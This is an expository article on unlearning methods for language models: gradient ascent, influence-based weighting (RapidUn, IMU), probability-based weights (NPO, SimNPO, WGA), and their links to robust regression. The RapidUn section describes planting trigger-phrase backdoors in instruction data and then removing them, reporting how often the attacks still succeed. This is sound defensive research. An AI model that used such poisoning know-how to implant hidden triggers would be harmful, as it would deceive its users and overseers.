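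$$\Delta L_R\approx\eta\,\langle g_i,g_R\rangle.$$

Kim and colleagues applied this formula to requests containing unknown facts. A positive inner product means that the step raises the retain loss, while a negative one means that forgetting the example improves the retained abilities.

In a logistic model, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $-(1-p_i)\,y_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the right label $y_i$. Its length is $(1-p_i)\|x_i\|$, so

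$$\Delta L_R\approx\eta\cdot\underbrace{(1-p_i)}_{\text{error}}\cdot\underbrace{\|x_i\|}_{\text{leverage}}\cdot\underbrace{\cos\varphi_i}_{\text{alignment}}\cdot\|g_R\|,$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. The last factor, $\|g_R\|$, is the same for every forget example at a given step.

In this example, the model has parameters $(1,1)$ and there is one retain example, with input $(0,2)$. The table shows three possible forget examples. All labels are 1, and the step size is 0.5. The model gives each forget example a probability of 0.88, so all three have the same loss (0.127) and the same error (0.12).

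| Forget input | Leverage | Alignment | Predicted change in retain loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | +0.014 | +0.015 |
| (−4, 6) | 7.21 | 0.83 | +0.085 | +0.117 |
| (6, −4) | 7.21 | −0.55 | −0.057 | −0.046 |

A step on $(-4,6)$ does about eight times as much damage as a step on $(1,1)$. The formula predicts a factor of six, nearly all of it from leverage. The input $(6,-4)$ has the same length as $(-4,6)$, but a step on it lowers the retain loss because its gradient points the other way.

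The same split works for a language model. In the last layer, the gradient for one token is $(p-e_y)h^\top$, so the inner product for a forget token and a retain token is

$$\langle p_F-e_F,\;p_R-e_R\rangle\cdot\langle h_F,h_R\rangle.$$

The length of $p_F-e_F$ is the error, and the length of the feature vector $h_F$ is the leverage. Alignment now depends on both the directions of the error vectors and the directions of the feature vectors. If the two tokens have the same correct answer, the inner product of their error vectors is never negative, so ascent on one harms the other whenever their features are similar. If the correct answers differ, this inner product can be negative, because lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of the rest.

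When a transformer rescales $h$ just before the last layer, examples can differ only slightly in leverage in that layer. In earlier layers, leverage depends instead on the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, whose size can vary.

### Why limiting the error is not enough

Statisticians met this problem in robust regression in the 1970s. In linear regression, the influence of a data point is $H^{-1}\psi(r)\,x$, where $r$ is the *residual*, the difference between the actual and predicted values. Huber's estimate bounds $\psi(r)$ but not $x$, so a point with a sufficiently extreme input can have arbitrarily large influence.

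Statisticians measure leverage relative to the other data. For an input $x_i$ and a matrix $X$ of all the inputs, it is

$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and its average is the number of coefficients divided by the number of data points. An input has high leverage if it lies far from the other inputs in a direction where they vary little. A gradient-ascent step does not adjust for this variation, just as it omits the inverse Hessian that appears in the deletion formula. Its size depends only on the length of the gradient.

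Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, re-examined a study of house prices and air pollution in 506 census tracts around Boston. He measured how much each tract's predicted price changes when the tract itself is left out of the fit, in units of its standard error. This measure, called DFFITS, is essentially leverage times residual:

$$\text{DFFITS}_i=\sqrt{\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}}\;e_i^*,$$

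where $e_i^*$ is a standardised residual. Tract 372 had the largest residual, 4.51, but its DFFITS was only 0.71. Tract 381, in Charlestown, had more than ten times the average leverage and a DFFITS of 1.66. Its residual, which works out at about 2.56, fell just short of Welsch's cutoff of 2.58, so a list of large residuals would have missed the most influential tract in the data.

Huber's method hardly helped with the crime coefficient, which these points distorted most. The coefficient's size was 0.0119 under least squares and 0.0110 under Huber's method. It rose to 0.0191 when Welsch deleted five influential tracts. Tract 381 still had a DFFITS of 1.20 under Huber's weights.

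Methods that use only residuals often miss high-leverage points. The chapter *Low Breakdown Regression Procedures* explains that such a point pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its residual is small and it keeps most of its weight.

*Bounded-influence regression* limits the product of error and leverage instead. Many of these methods solve an equation of the form

$$\sum_i u(x_i)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma\,v(x_i)}\right)x_i=0,$$

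where $\sigma$ is the scale of the residuals, and $u$ and $v$ depend only on the inputs. Let $\pi(x)$ be a number that shrinks as leverage grows. *Mallows weights* use $u=\pi$ and $v=1$, which reduces the weight of every high-leverage point, however well it fits. *Schweppe weights* use $u=v=\pi$. With Huber's $\psi$ and threshold $k$, the weight is then

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{k\,\sigma\,\pi(x)}{|r|}\right),$$

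so a high-leverage point keeps its full weight if it fits well and loses weight at a smaller residual than an ordinary point would.

For example, take two points with input 10, one with residual 0.05 and the other with residual 2. Set $k=\sigma=1$ and $\pi(x)=1/|x|$. The pull in the table is the weight times the residual times the input.

| Method | Residual 0.05: weight | Residual 0.05: pull | Residual 2: weight | Residual 2: pull |
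|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Huber | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mallows | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Schweppe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |

Mallows and Schweppe weights treat the badly fitting point identically, but only Mallows weights nearly discard the point that fits well. In regression, this makes the slope estimate less precise, because an extreme input that follows the trend carries a lot of information about the slope.

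Welsch used a simple Schweppe-type rule. Tracts with a DFFITS of at most 0.34 kept a weight of 1, and each of the others got a weight of 0.34 divided by its DFFITS, or about 0.2 for tract 381. After one round of reweighting, tract 381's DFFITS fell to 0.13, and the largest in the data was 0.75.

Krasker and Welsch (1982) then looked for the most precise estimator that keeps the influence of any small subset of the data within a chosen bound. They proposed a Schweppe-type estimator and proved that it meets a first-order condition for being the most precise.

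Bounded influence does not guarantee a high breakdown point. Lawrence (2003) warns in *Cluster-Based Bounded Influence Regression* that a small percentage of outliers can make these methods fail. Several bad points close together can pull the fit even if each alone has little influence.

### Weights that depend only on probability

Many weighting schemes for unlearning depend only on how probable the forget example still is under the model. By analogy with Huber's estimate, these schemes limit the effect of an example's error but not the effect of its leverage. This is an inference from the regression case.

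If the weight on an example is a function $v(p)$ of its probability, the weighted pull in a logistic model has length $v(p)(1-p)\|x\|$. With $v(p)=p$, the product $v(p)(1-p)$ never exceeds one quarter, but at the same probability an example with an input ten times as long still pulls ten times as hard. All three forget examples in the first table have a probability of 0.88, so any weight of this kind is the same for all three. It can shorten all the steps, but it cannot change the factor of six between the predicted damage from $(-4,6)$ and from $(1,1)$.

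Memorised examples also resemble the high-leverage points that Huber's weights fail to downweight. A large model can fit even an unusual training example, so the example's probability is high when unlearning starts, and a probability-based weight is close to its maximum. The gradient grows as the model forgets the example, and the weight may not have fallen far by the time the example's pull peaks. With $v(p)=p$, it peaks at a probability of one half.

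The developer could borrow a remedy from regression and either multiply the weight by a factor that shrinks with leverage, as Mallows did, or limit the length of each example's whole gradient, which is closer to Schweppe's method. If the limit is $c$, one step on one example raises the retain loss by at most $\eta\,c\,\|g_R\|$ to first order.

Neither remedy accounts for alignment, so both would shrink the step on $(6,-4)$ as much as the step on $(-4,6)$, even though the first is helpful. Huang and colleagues' adversary searched directly for the most harmful images, so it could exploit all three factors at once.

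### What the G-effect showed about existing objectives

Alignment requires information about the retain set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, used it to compare unlearning methods step by step. They define the *G-effect* of an unlearning loss $\mathcal L_u$ at step $t$ as

$$e^{(t)}=\big\langle\nabla\mathcal R(D;w_t),\ \nabla\mathcal L_u(D_u;w_t)\big\rangle,$$

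where $D_u$ is the forget set and $\mathcal R$ measures the model's error on a dataset $D$, by default with the cross-entropy. If $D$ is the forget set, a negative value means that the step makes the model forget. If $D$ is other data, a negative value means damage. For gradient ascent, the G-effect on retained data is the inner product $\langle g_F,g_R\rangle$ with the sign reversed.

Wang and colleagues first derive this inner product for a whole run by expanding the error around the original model. They replace a curvature-dependent matrix in the expansion with a constant. Because this approximation gets worse as the model moves away from its starting point, they recompute the G-effect at each step. They acknowledge that the G-effect still leaves out curvature and that cross-entropy may be a misleading measure of a model's knowledge.

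They tracked several methods on TOFU's 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, over about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about zero to $-3.5\times10^5$, mostly between steps 20 and 40. The G-effect on retained data followed almost the same path, although before step 20 the forgetting could outweigh the damage. The values returned towards zero at the end of the run, which means that the later steps did less additional harm, not that the model recovered.

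Wang and colleagues attribute the explosion to a factor of $1/p$, which they call inverse confidence, but this explanation is incomplete. The gradient of $\log p$ equals $\tfrac1p\nabla p$, and although $1/p$ exceeded $10^{17}$ by about step 30, $\nabla p$ contains a factor of $p$ that cancels it. The error term for a token never exceeds $\sqrt2$, so a G-effect in the hundreds of thousands requires growth in leverage, the retain gradient or both. Such growth would fit the exploding parameter gradients that Garg and colleagues measured in a different model.

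The results by layer also suggest that the gradient's location in the model matters. The G-effect of gradient ascent was much larger in layers 1 to 11 than in the middle and later layers. It was large in the output layer and negligible in the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

NPO had a smaller G-effect than gradient ascent on both kinds of data, so it forgot less and did less damage. Wang and colleagues then compared the weight NPO gives each forget example with the effect that ascent on that example would have. NPO tended to give large weights to examples whose forgetting did little damage, but these often contributed little to forgetting too. Some examples that would have contributed a lot to forgetting with almost no damage received small weights, while some harmful examples received weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A weight based on probability therefore partly tracked the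 damage, as one would expect if it captures only one of the three factors.

Wang and colleagues found that no method they tried kept the G-effect on retained data from going negative. RMU, which pushes the model's internal features for forget examples towards a random vector, damaged retained abilities to a similar degree, though the result depended heavily on the layer. Training the model on replacement answers made it forget only in the early steps, and later steps could restore the original knowledge. They concluded that an explicit retain term is still necessary. In their comparison with NPO, a penalty on departing from the original predictions protected retained abilities better than ordinary descent on the retain set.

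### RapidUn: weights from four kinds of influence

The G-effect is a diagnostic tool, while *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) turns similar information into weights. The details here follow the revised version of the paper, which was first posted in December 2025.

The main experiment tests the removal of a planted behaviour. Zhao and colleagues inserted trigger phrases into 799 of 7,991 training examples from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions and responses, and replaced those examples' responses with science-fiction nonsense. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the modified data. The unlearning method used about 40 of the poisoned examples as its forget set and 120 clean ones as its retain set, and could change only LoRA adapters.

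The method has four steps.

1. **Estimate influence.** An existing tool, RapidIn, estimates from gradients how much each example influences each other example. With 40 forget and 120 retain examples, this takes 25,600 estimates. Averaging them gives every forget example two numbers, its influence on the forget set (FF) and on the retain set (FR). Every retain example likewise gets an influence on the retain set (RR) and on the forget set (RF).

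2. **Combine.** The basic scores are $S_f=\text{FF}-\text{FR}$ for forget examples and $S_r=\text{RR}-\text{RF}$ for retain examples. A forget example therefore scores highly if it has a lot of influence on the other forget examples and little on the retain set. In the poisoning experiments, Zhao and colleagues also subtract versions of FF, FR and RF that use only the tokens of the poisoned answers. The extra FF term works against the first term of $S_f$.

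3. **Scale and clip.** The method subtracts the median from each score and divides by 1.4826 times the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance from the median. The constant makes this comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The method then divides by a temperature, 0.7 for forget examples and 1.2 for retain examples, clips the result to the range from $\log0.2$ to $\log3$, and takes the exponential.

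4. **Normalise and train.** Dividing by the average gives weights with a mean of 1 in each set. The weights stay fixed while the model trains on the weighted form of gradient difference.

Suppose five forget examples have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1. After scaling, division by 0.7 and clipping, the exponentials are 0.20, 0.38, 1, 2.62 and 3, and the final weights are 0.14, 0.26, 0.69, 1.82 and 2.08. If the method used the mean and standard deviation instead, the outlier would inflate both. The first four examples would then have scaled scores between −0.58 and −0.42 and receive nearly the same weight.

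The robust statistics in RapidUn thus protect the weights from extreme scores but do not limit the influence of extreme examples, since the example with a score of 50 still gets the largest weight. The forget examples also keep their negative sign in the objective, so the weighted objective still has no minimum. The run ends after two passes through the data.

The table gives the share of prompts with a trigger that still produced a contaminated answer, both for triggers in the training data and for new ones. The perplexity figures are for clean answers. Lower is better in every column.

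| Model | Clean perplexity | Attacks, known triggers | Attacks, new triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 50.5 | 84.4% | 46.2% |
| Equal weights | 45.3 | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| FF and RR only | 44.9 | 16.3% | 10.9% |
| Full RapidUn | 44.6 | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Retrained on clean data | 30.6 | 5.0% | 4.5% |

RapidUn beat equal weights on every measure. But perplexity improved even with equal weights, so there was no collapse to prevent in this experiment. Most of the gain came from FF and RR, which measure influence within each set. Adding FR and RF, the terms that connect forgetting to retained abilities, changed the scores about as much as changing the random seed did.

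A further test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the forget weights improve forgetting but do not protect the retain set. Applying only the forget weights worsened clean perplexity to 46.7, from 45.3 with equal weights. Applying only the retain weights improved it to 44.4 but hardly reduced the attacks.

The evidence for the protective effect is better when the forget and retain sets are similar. Zhao and colleagues replaced the retain set with clean examples chosen for their similarity to the forget set. Compared with a dissimilar retain set, this raised perplexity from 45.2 to 48.5 under equal weights, but only from 44.4 to 45.1 under RapidUn. High similarity should mean strong alignment, and information about the retain set ought to matter most when alignment is strong.

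On another model, Mistral-7B, RapidUn reduced attacks with known triggers to 22.4 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent under equal weights. Perplexity rose from 43.5 to 46.9, so the weights did not prevent all the damage. On TOFU's 5 per cent task, forget quality was 0.53 and model utility 0.52, compared with 0.13 and 0.37 under equal weights. The best competing method, BalDRO-DV, which emphasises examples that are hard to unlearn, came within 0.01 on both.

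### IMU: more weight for influential examples

*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest weights to the forget examples with the most influence, apparently the opposite of the recommendation in bounded-influence regression. It uses no retain data. (This Fan is not the Fan whose team searched for worst-case forget sets.)

For each forget example, IMU estimates how much the loss on the whole forget set would rise if the example had not been in the training data:

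$$\Delta_i=\frac1N\,g_F^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. It drops examples with a negative score, takes the square root of the others to keep a few from dominating, and scales the weights to add up to 1. To save computation, it calculates the gradients and an approximate Hessian for the final classification layer only, using the forget set. By default, it also updates only that layer.

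The main experiments make an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the retain set to 75.9 per cent, while IMU kept it at 98.9 per cent. Both brought accuracy on the forgotten class below 1 per cent. In another test, ascent on only the most influential 5 per cent of the forget images erased the class and left retain accuracy at 99.8 per cent, compared with 97.9 per cent when IMU used all the images.

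It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. When Fan and colleagues let IMU update every layer, retain accuracy fell to 63.5 per cent, lower than with plain ascent. If plain ascent updated the whole network, as it normally does, much of IMU's advantage may come from leaving most of the network unchanged.

Forgetting a whole class is also unusually easy, because a retrained classifier never predicts a class it has not seen. When Fan and colleagues instead chose a random tenth of the images to forget, the retrained model still classified 94.3 per cent of them correctly. IMU lowered accuracy on those images from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent, about a sixth of the way to the retrained model's accuracy.

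### Why opposite policies can both be reasonable

The first two forget examples in the logistic model show why someone might want to emphasise an influential example. One step on $(-4,6)$ lowers the retain example's margin by 0.72, compared with 0.12 for $(1,1)$. But it also lowers the margin of the forget example itself by 3.10, compared with 0.12. For each unit of forgetting, the retain example therefore loses 0.23 in one case and a full unit in the other. In a linear model this ratio is

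$$\frac{\text{fall in retain margin}}{\text{fall in forget margin}}=\frac{\langle x_i,x_R\rangle}{\|x_i\|^2}=\cos\varphi_i\,\frac{\|x_R\|}{\|x_i\|}$$

when the labels agree, and it does not depend on the step size.

So leverage increases the damage per step but reduces the damage per unit of forgetting. If the step size is fixed, it makes sense to give high-leverage examples less weight. If the developer is aiming for a fixed amount of forgetting and can shorten the steps, it may make sense to give them more weight. Strong positive alignment is harmful in both cases.

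Bounded-influence regression and IMU also use different kinds of influence. Bounded-influence regression limits how far one point can move the estimate, while IMU measures an example's effect on the forget loss, where a large effect is desirable. IMU's policy works well if the examples that most affect the forget set are not also the ones that most affect the retain set. If both effects come from the same features, giving these examples more weight does more damage to retained abilities, and IMU cannot detect this because it uses no retain data. RapidUn's FR term directly addresses this case, but the evidence that it helps is mixed.

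### Can developers trust influence estimates?

A serious objection is that influence functions may be wrong for deep networks, which do not satisfy the assumptions behind the formula. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining and concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile. The estimates often failed to predict what retraining would do, and their accuracy varied with the network's depth, width, architecture and regularisation.

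Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) defended influence functions by arguing that retraining is the wrong comparison. In a neural network, influence functions come closer to predicting the effect of adjusting the existing model to a change in the data while keeping it near its current weights and predictions. This makes them more useful for understanding a trained model than their poor match with retraining suggests. The defense helps less with unlearning, where the retrained model is the standard.

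The objection is weaker against the inner-product formula, which contains no inverse Hessian and does not predict the results of retraining. It predicts how the next step will affect the current model, and a developer can check this by taking the step and measuring the retain loss. But the prediction holds only for short steps and soon goes out of date. RapidUn and IMU still compute their weights only once, at the start. Fan and colleagues found that recomputing the weights every epoch made almost no difference and took four times as long, but most of the network does not change in their main setup. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights may miss changes in the model during unlearning.

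A weighting scheme can also tolerate errors that would ruin a prediction, because it mainly needs to rank the examples roughly correctly. Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.992 between their scores for the last layer and scores for the full model. This shows that the two estimates agree, but not that either matches the results of retraining.

A more practical test is whether better estimates lead to better unlearning. Zhao and colleagues kept the rest of RapidUn fixed and replaced only the scores. With random scores, 25.8 per cent of attacks with known triggers succeeded, about the same as with equal weights. RapidIn's influence scores reduced this to 15.4 per cent, so they contain useful information. But scores based on each example's loss alone reduced it to 16.8 per cent and took less than a third as much computation to produce. A simple measure of text similarity gave slightly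 lower perplexity than RapidIn, though 18.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

The evidence from IMU is mixed. Using the full training set for the Hessian raised retain accuracy from 98.6 to 99.5 per cent. Computing influence across all layers, which ought to be more faithful than using the last layer alone, lowered test accuracy from 92.3 to 89.1 per cent and took more than eight times as long. In the same experiment, Fan and colleagues found that influence-based weights kept retain accuracy at 98.6 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for weights based on loss and 91.7 per cent for weights based on gradient length, so the extra computation seems to have been worthwhile here.

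## Weights that fade as an example is forgotten

RapidUn and IMU compute their weights once, before unlearning starts. A cheaper and more widely used kind of weight depends only on the probability that the model currently gives a forget example, so it shrinks during unlearning as that probability falls. Each update is an ascent step multiplied by the weight $v$:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,v\,\nabla_w\log p.$$

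Here $p$ is the probability of a forget token or a whole forget answer. The loss is $-\log p$, so setting $v=1$ gives plain gradient ascent.

NPO did not begin as a weighting scheme. It comes from preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers, a better one and a worse one. Zhang and colleagues dropped the better answer and put the forget answer in the place of the worse one. This gives the loss

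$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta),$$

where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. Differentiating the loss gives a weight times the gradient of $\log p$. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, replaced $r$ with an average probability per token and called the result SimNPO. (This is the Fan who led the search for worst-case forget sets, and Zhang is a co-author.)

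Two other weights apply to single tokens. Wang and colleagues proposed *weighted gradient ascent* (WGA), which weights each token by a power of its probability. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar *saturation weight*, with a constant $\tau$, in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025). In the table, $m$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $g$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities.

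| Method | Weight $v$ | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1$ | Every token |
| WGA | $p^\beta$ | Each token separately |
| Saturation weight | $p/(p+\tau)$ | Each token separately |
| NPO | $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ | The whole answer |
| SimNPO | $\dfrac1m\cdot\dfrac{2g^\beta}{1+g^\beta}$ | The whole answer |

Each method has its own $\beta$, and the values are not comparable across methods. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) runs eleven methods on TOFU and MUSE. On TOFU, it sets $\beta$ to 0.1 for NPO, 2.5 for SimNPO and 5 for WGA. The next table shows the effect of the weights on a one-token answer that starts with a probability of 0.9, with $\tau=1$.

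| Current $p$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | Saturation | WGA, $\beta=1$ | SimNPO, $\beta=2.5$ | WGA, $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.006 | $10^{-5}$ |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.40 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ | $10^{-30}$ |

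NPO's weight hardly changes here. It falls to one half only when the answer's probability has dropped by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A single token would have to become extremely improbable to reach that point, but a long answer reaches it quickly because its probability is a product of many token probabilities.

### Between Huber and Tukey

Multiplying the weight by the error $1-p$ gives the pull on the correct token's logit. Under plain ascent, this pull rises to 1 as the token is forgotten and stays there, like Huber's $\psi$. Under WGA it is $p^\beta(1-p)$, which is small for a memorised token, peaks at $p=\beta/(1+\beta)$ and then falls back towards zero, like Tukey's biweight. The peak is at $p=0.5$ for $\beta=1$ and $p=0.83$ for $\beta=5$, so with a larger $\beta$ the pull starts to fade earlier. The pull also redescends under the other three weights, though under NPO it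 does so very late for a single token.

Unlike the biweight's, none of these weights reaches exactly zero. A forgotten example therefore keeps a small influence on the model, which continues to drift at the logarithmic rate that Zhang and colleagues proved for NPO. Some redescending estimators in statistics also have weights that never reach zero, but the good data keep those estimates stable. In unlearning, only the retain term can keep the model stable.

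A developer could copy the biweight and set an example's weight to zero when its probability falls below a cut-off. The natural cut-off would be the example's probability under the retrained reference, which is the missing target that Georgiev and colleagues described.

The weights also differ for examples the model never knew. NPO gives such an example the full weight of 1 at the start, whereas WGA with $\beta=1$ gives a token with probability 0.01 a weight of 0.01 from the first step. WGA should therefore do less damage than NPO at the start on the unknown facts that Kim and colleagues added to their forget requests, though this is only an inference from the formulas.

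### The loss behind WGA

WGA is also ordinary gradient ascent on a different loss, the *generalised cross-entropy*

$$\ell_\beta=\frac{1-p^\beta}{\beta}.$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_w\,\ell_\beta=-p^{\beta-1}\,\nabla_w p=-p^\beta\,\nabla_w\log p,$$

so a step up this gradient is exactly the WGA step. As $\beta$ approaches zero the loss becomes the usual cross-entropy, and at $\beta=1$ it is simply $1-p$. It can never exceed $1/\beta$. A token with a probability of one in a million has a cross-entropy of 13.8, but its generalised cross-entropy is just under 1 for $\beta=1$ and 0.2 for $\beta=5$.

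Zhilu Zhang (not the Zhang of NPO) and Mert Sabuncu introduced this loss in 2018 for training image classifiers on data with some wrong labels. If a classifier assigns a label a very low probability, the label may well be wrong, and the factor $p^\beta$ keeps it from dominating the training. Wang and colleagues were trying to cancel the $1/p$ that they blamed for the excesses of gradient ascent, and the formulas above show that they arrived at the same factor.

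The bound affects whether the objective has a minimum. With cross-entropy, the gradient-difference objective can fall to minus infinity unless the retain losses grow at least as fast as the weighted forget losses in every direction. A forget loss with an upper limit eventually stops growing, so in the logistic model this condition holds for any $\lambda$, and the objective can't fall to minus infinity. NPO's objective can't either, because its loss is never below zero. Both objectives may still have no minimum. If the model can lower the forget probabilities along some direction without affecting the retain set, the objective approaches its lower limit only as the parameters go to infinity.

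The equivalence holds only if the software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. If it differentiates the whole product $p^\beta\log p$ instead, the gradient gets an extra factor of $1+\beta\log p$, which changes sign at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. For a single token, descent on that product would settle at a probability of 0.37 with $\beta=1$ and at 0.82 with $\beta=5$, so the model would hardly forget.

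Robust statistics has used the same weight for longer. In 1998 Ayanendranath Basu, Ian Harris, Nils Hjort and Chris Jones proposed fitting a probability model $f_\theta$ by minimising its *density power divergence* from the data, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Their estimate solves

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_\theta(x_i)^\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(x_i)=\int f_\theta(x)^{1+\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log f_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

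On the left, every data point has the weight $f_\theta^\beta$, as in WGA. The right-hand side corrects the bias that these weights would otherwise introduce. The generalised cross-entropy omits this correction. The correction is zero by symmetry for the centre of a normal distribution. With the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 1,000, a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a search that starts at the median ends at 9.5, the same answer as the biweight, because the outlier's weight is negligible.

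### Whole answers and single tokens

Suppose a forget answer has 40 tokens, and unlearning lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.5. The answer's probability falls by a factor of $(0.5/0.9)^{40}$, or about $6\times10^{-11}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this gives $r^\beta=0.095$ and an NPO weight of 0.17. If we apply the same formula to each token separately, $r$ is 0.56 and the weight is 0.97, so the ascent continues at nearly full strength.

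Wang and colleagues tested this token version of NPO, which they called TNPO, with $\beta$ set to 4 or 5. In the example, $\beta=4$ gives a token weight of 0.17, the same as the whole-answer weight at $\beta=0.1$, because 4 is 40 times 0.1. For whole-answer NPO they chose $\beta=0.5$, which would reduce the weight in the example to about 0.00002.

When tokens fall by different amounts, no choice of $\beta$ makes the whole-answer and token versions agree. Suppose five tokens that spell out a name fall from 0.9 to 0.001, and the other 35, ordinary words, stay at 0.9. With $\beta=0.1$, the whole-answer weight is 0.06 for every token, so the ascent nearly stops. The token version with $\beta=4$ gives the name almost no weight but keeps pushing down the ordinary words, which the model also uses in everything else it writes, with a weight of 1. Token weights should therefore make forgetting more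 thorough, but a retain term becomes more important for protecting the ordinary words.

### NPO on TOFU in 2024

When Zhang and colleagues introduced NPO in 2024, it did much better than the alternatives on TOFU. On the 1 per cent task, three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality. On the 5 per cent task, only NPO methods passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05. On the 10 per cent task, only NPO with a retain term passed it while keeping most of the model's utility.

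The comparison evaluated each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, and finding that epoch requires a retrained reference model. This matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality rose for several epochs and then stayed level.

The retain term also helped forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on the 10 per cent task, forget quality and utility both improved, but forget quality dropped again at higher weights. They suspect that the retain term preserves the format and grammar of the answers while NPO removes the facts. The retrained reference also gives fluent answers with wrong facts, so the two models come to resemble each other. NPO passed the threshold even when forgetting half the data, with a retain weight of 5, and nine tenths of it, with a weight of 12. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

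### SimNPO and the slow start

NPO's first step is the same as plain gradient ascent's, and the next steps differ little. Fan and colleagues measured NPO's example weights during the first epoch on TOFU and found most of them still close to 1. They also found that NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in the early epochs.

Fan and colleagues' second complaint is that NPO uses the summed log-probability of the answer, so at the start a long answer contributes more gradient than a short one. On TOFU's 5 per cent task, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers but only 0.58 on the shorter half. SimNPO divides the log-probability by the answer's length. They report that this helps even when $\beta$ is zero and the weights don't fade, so part of SimNPO's advantage has little to do with redescending weights.

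A small artificial experiment tested both complaints. A GPT-2 model learned sequences that move randomly among numbered states, with one group of states to keep and two to forget. When one forget group had sequences of 5 steps and the other of 20, NPO did more damage to the retained group than SimNPO for the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences. In a second test, the original training left out one forget group, so the model had memorised only the other. NPO treated the two groups more unequally than SimNPO, which makes it easy to overshoot on the group the model had not memorised.

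The difference on TOFU was modest. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on the 5 per cent task, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the average probability of the right answer on questions about retained authors.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
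| Gradient difference | $4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Both weighted methods nearly halved the probability of the retained answers. Model utility fell only slightly because it also covers real authors and general facts, on which scores did not drop much. The methods differed more on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, where the score for retained knowledge fell from 67.0 before unlearning to 23.7 with NPO and 48.3 with SimNPO.

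### Token weights in practice

Wang and colleagues compared WGA and TNPO with whole-answer NPO on TOFU, adding a penalty on departing from the original predictions on retain data. They measured *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest exactly, its extraction strength is 0.75. The score should stay high on retained answers and fall on forgotten ones. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

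| Method | 5% task: retained | 5% task: forgotten | 10% task: retained | 10% task: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| TNPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The token methods did much better on both counts, though tuning may explain part of the gap. When Yang and colleagues ran NPO on the same 5 per cent task with a smaller $\beta$ and ordinary descent on the retain set, its extraction strength on retained answers was 0.58 instead of 0.17.

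The two teams' goal also differs from what TOFU's forget quality measures. Wang and colleagues want the model to lose as much of the forgotten material as possible, whereas forget quality is higher when the model matches the retrained reference more closely. On the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, WGA had better extraction scores than NPO, but its forget quality was about $5\times10^{-17}$, far below NPO's $10^{-10}$.

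### Saturation against importance

A weight that fades is only one way to choose which tokens to emphasize. Yang and colleagues call it *saturation weighting*, because it concentrates on what the model has not yet forgotten. The alternative, *importance weighting*, concentrates on the tokens that carry the content. In an answer about where an invented author studied, those tokens are the names of the universities, not words like "completed".

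To test importance weighting, they labelled the tokens in TOFU's answers by hand. Four people reviewed each answer, and a token counted as important if at least two of them agreed that it was. Important tokens got a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3, fixed throughout the run. The saturation weight was $p/(p+\tau)$ with $\tau=1$. The combined weight was the product of the two, with importance weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives extraction strength on the 1 per cent task without a retain term.

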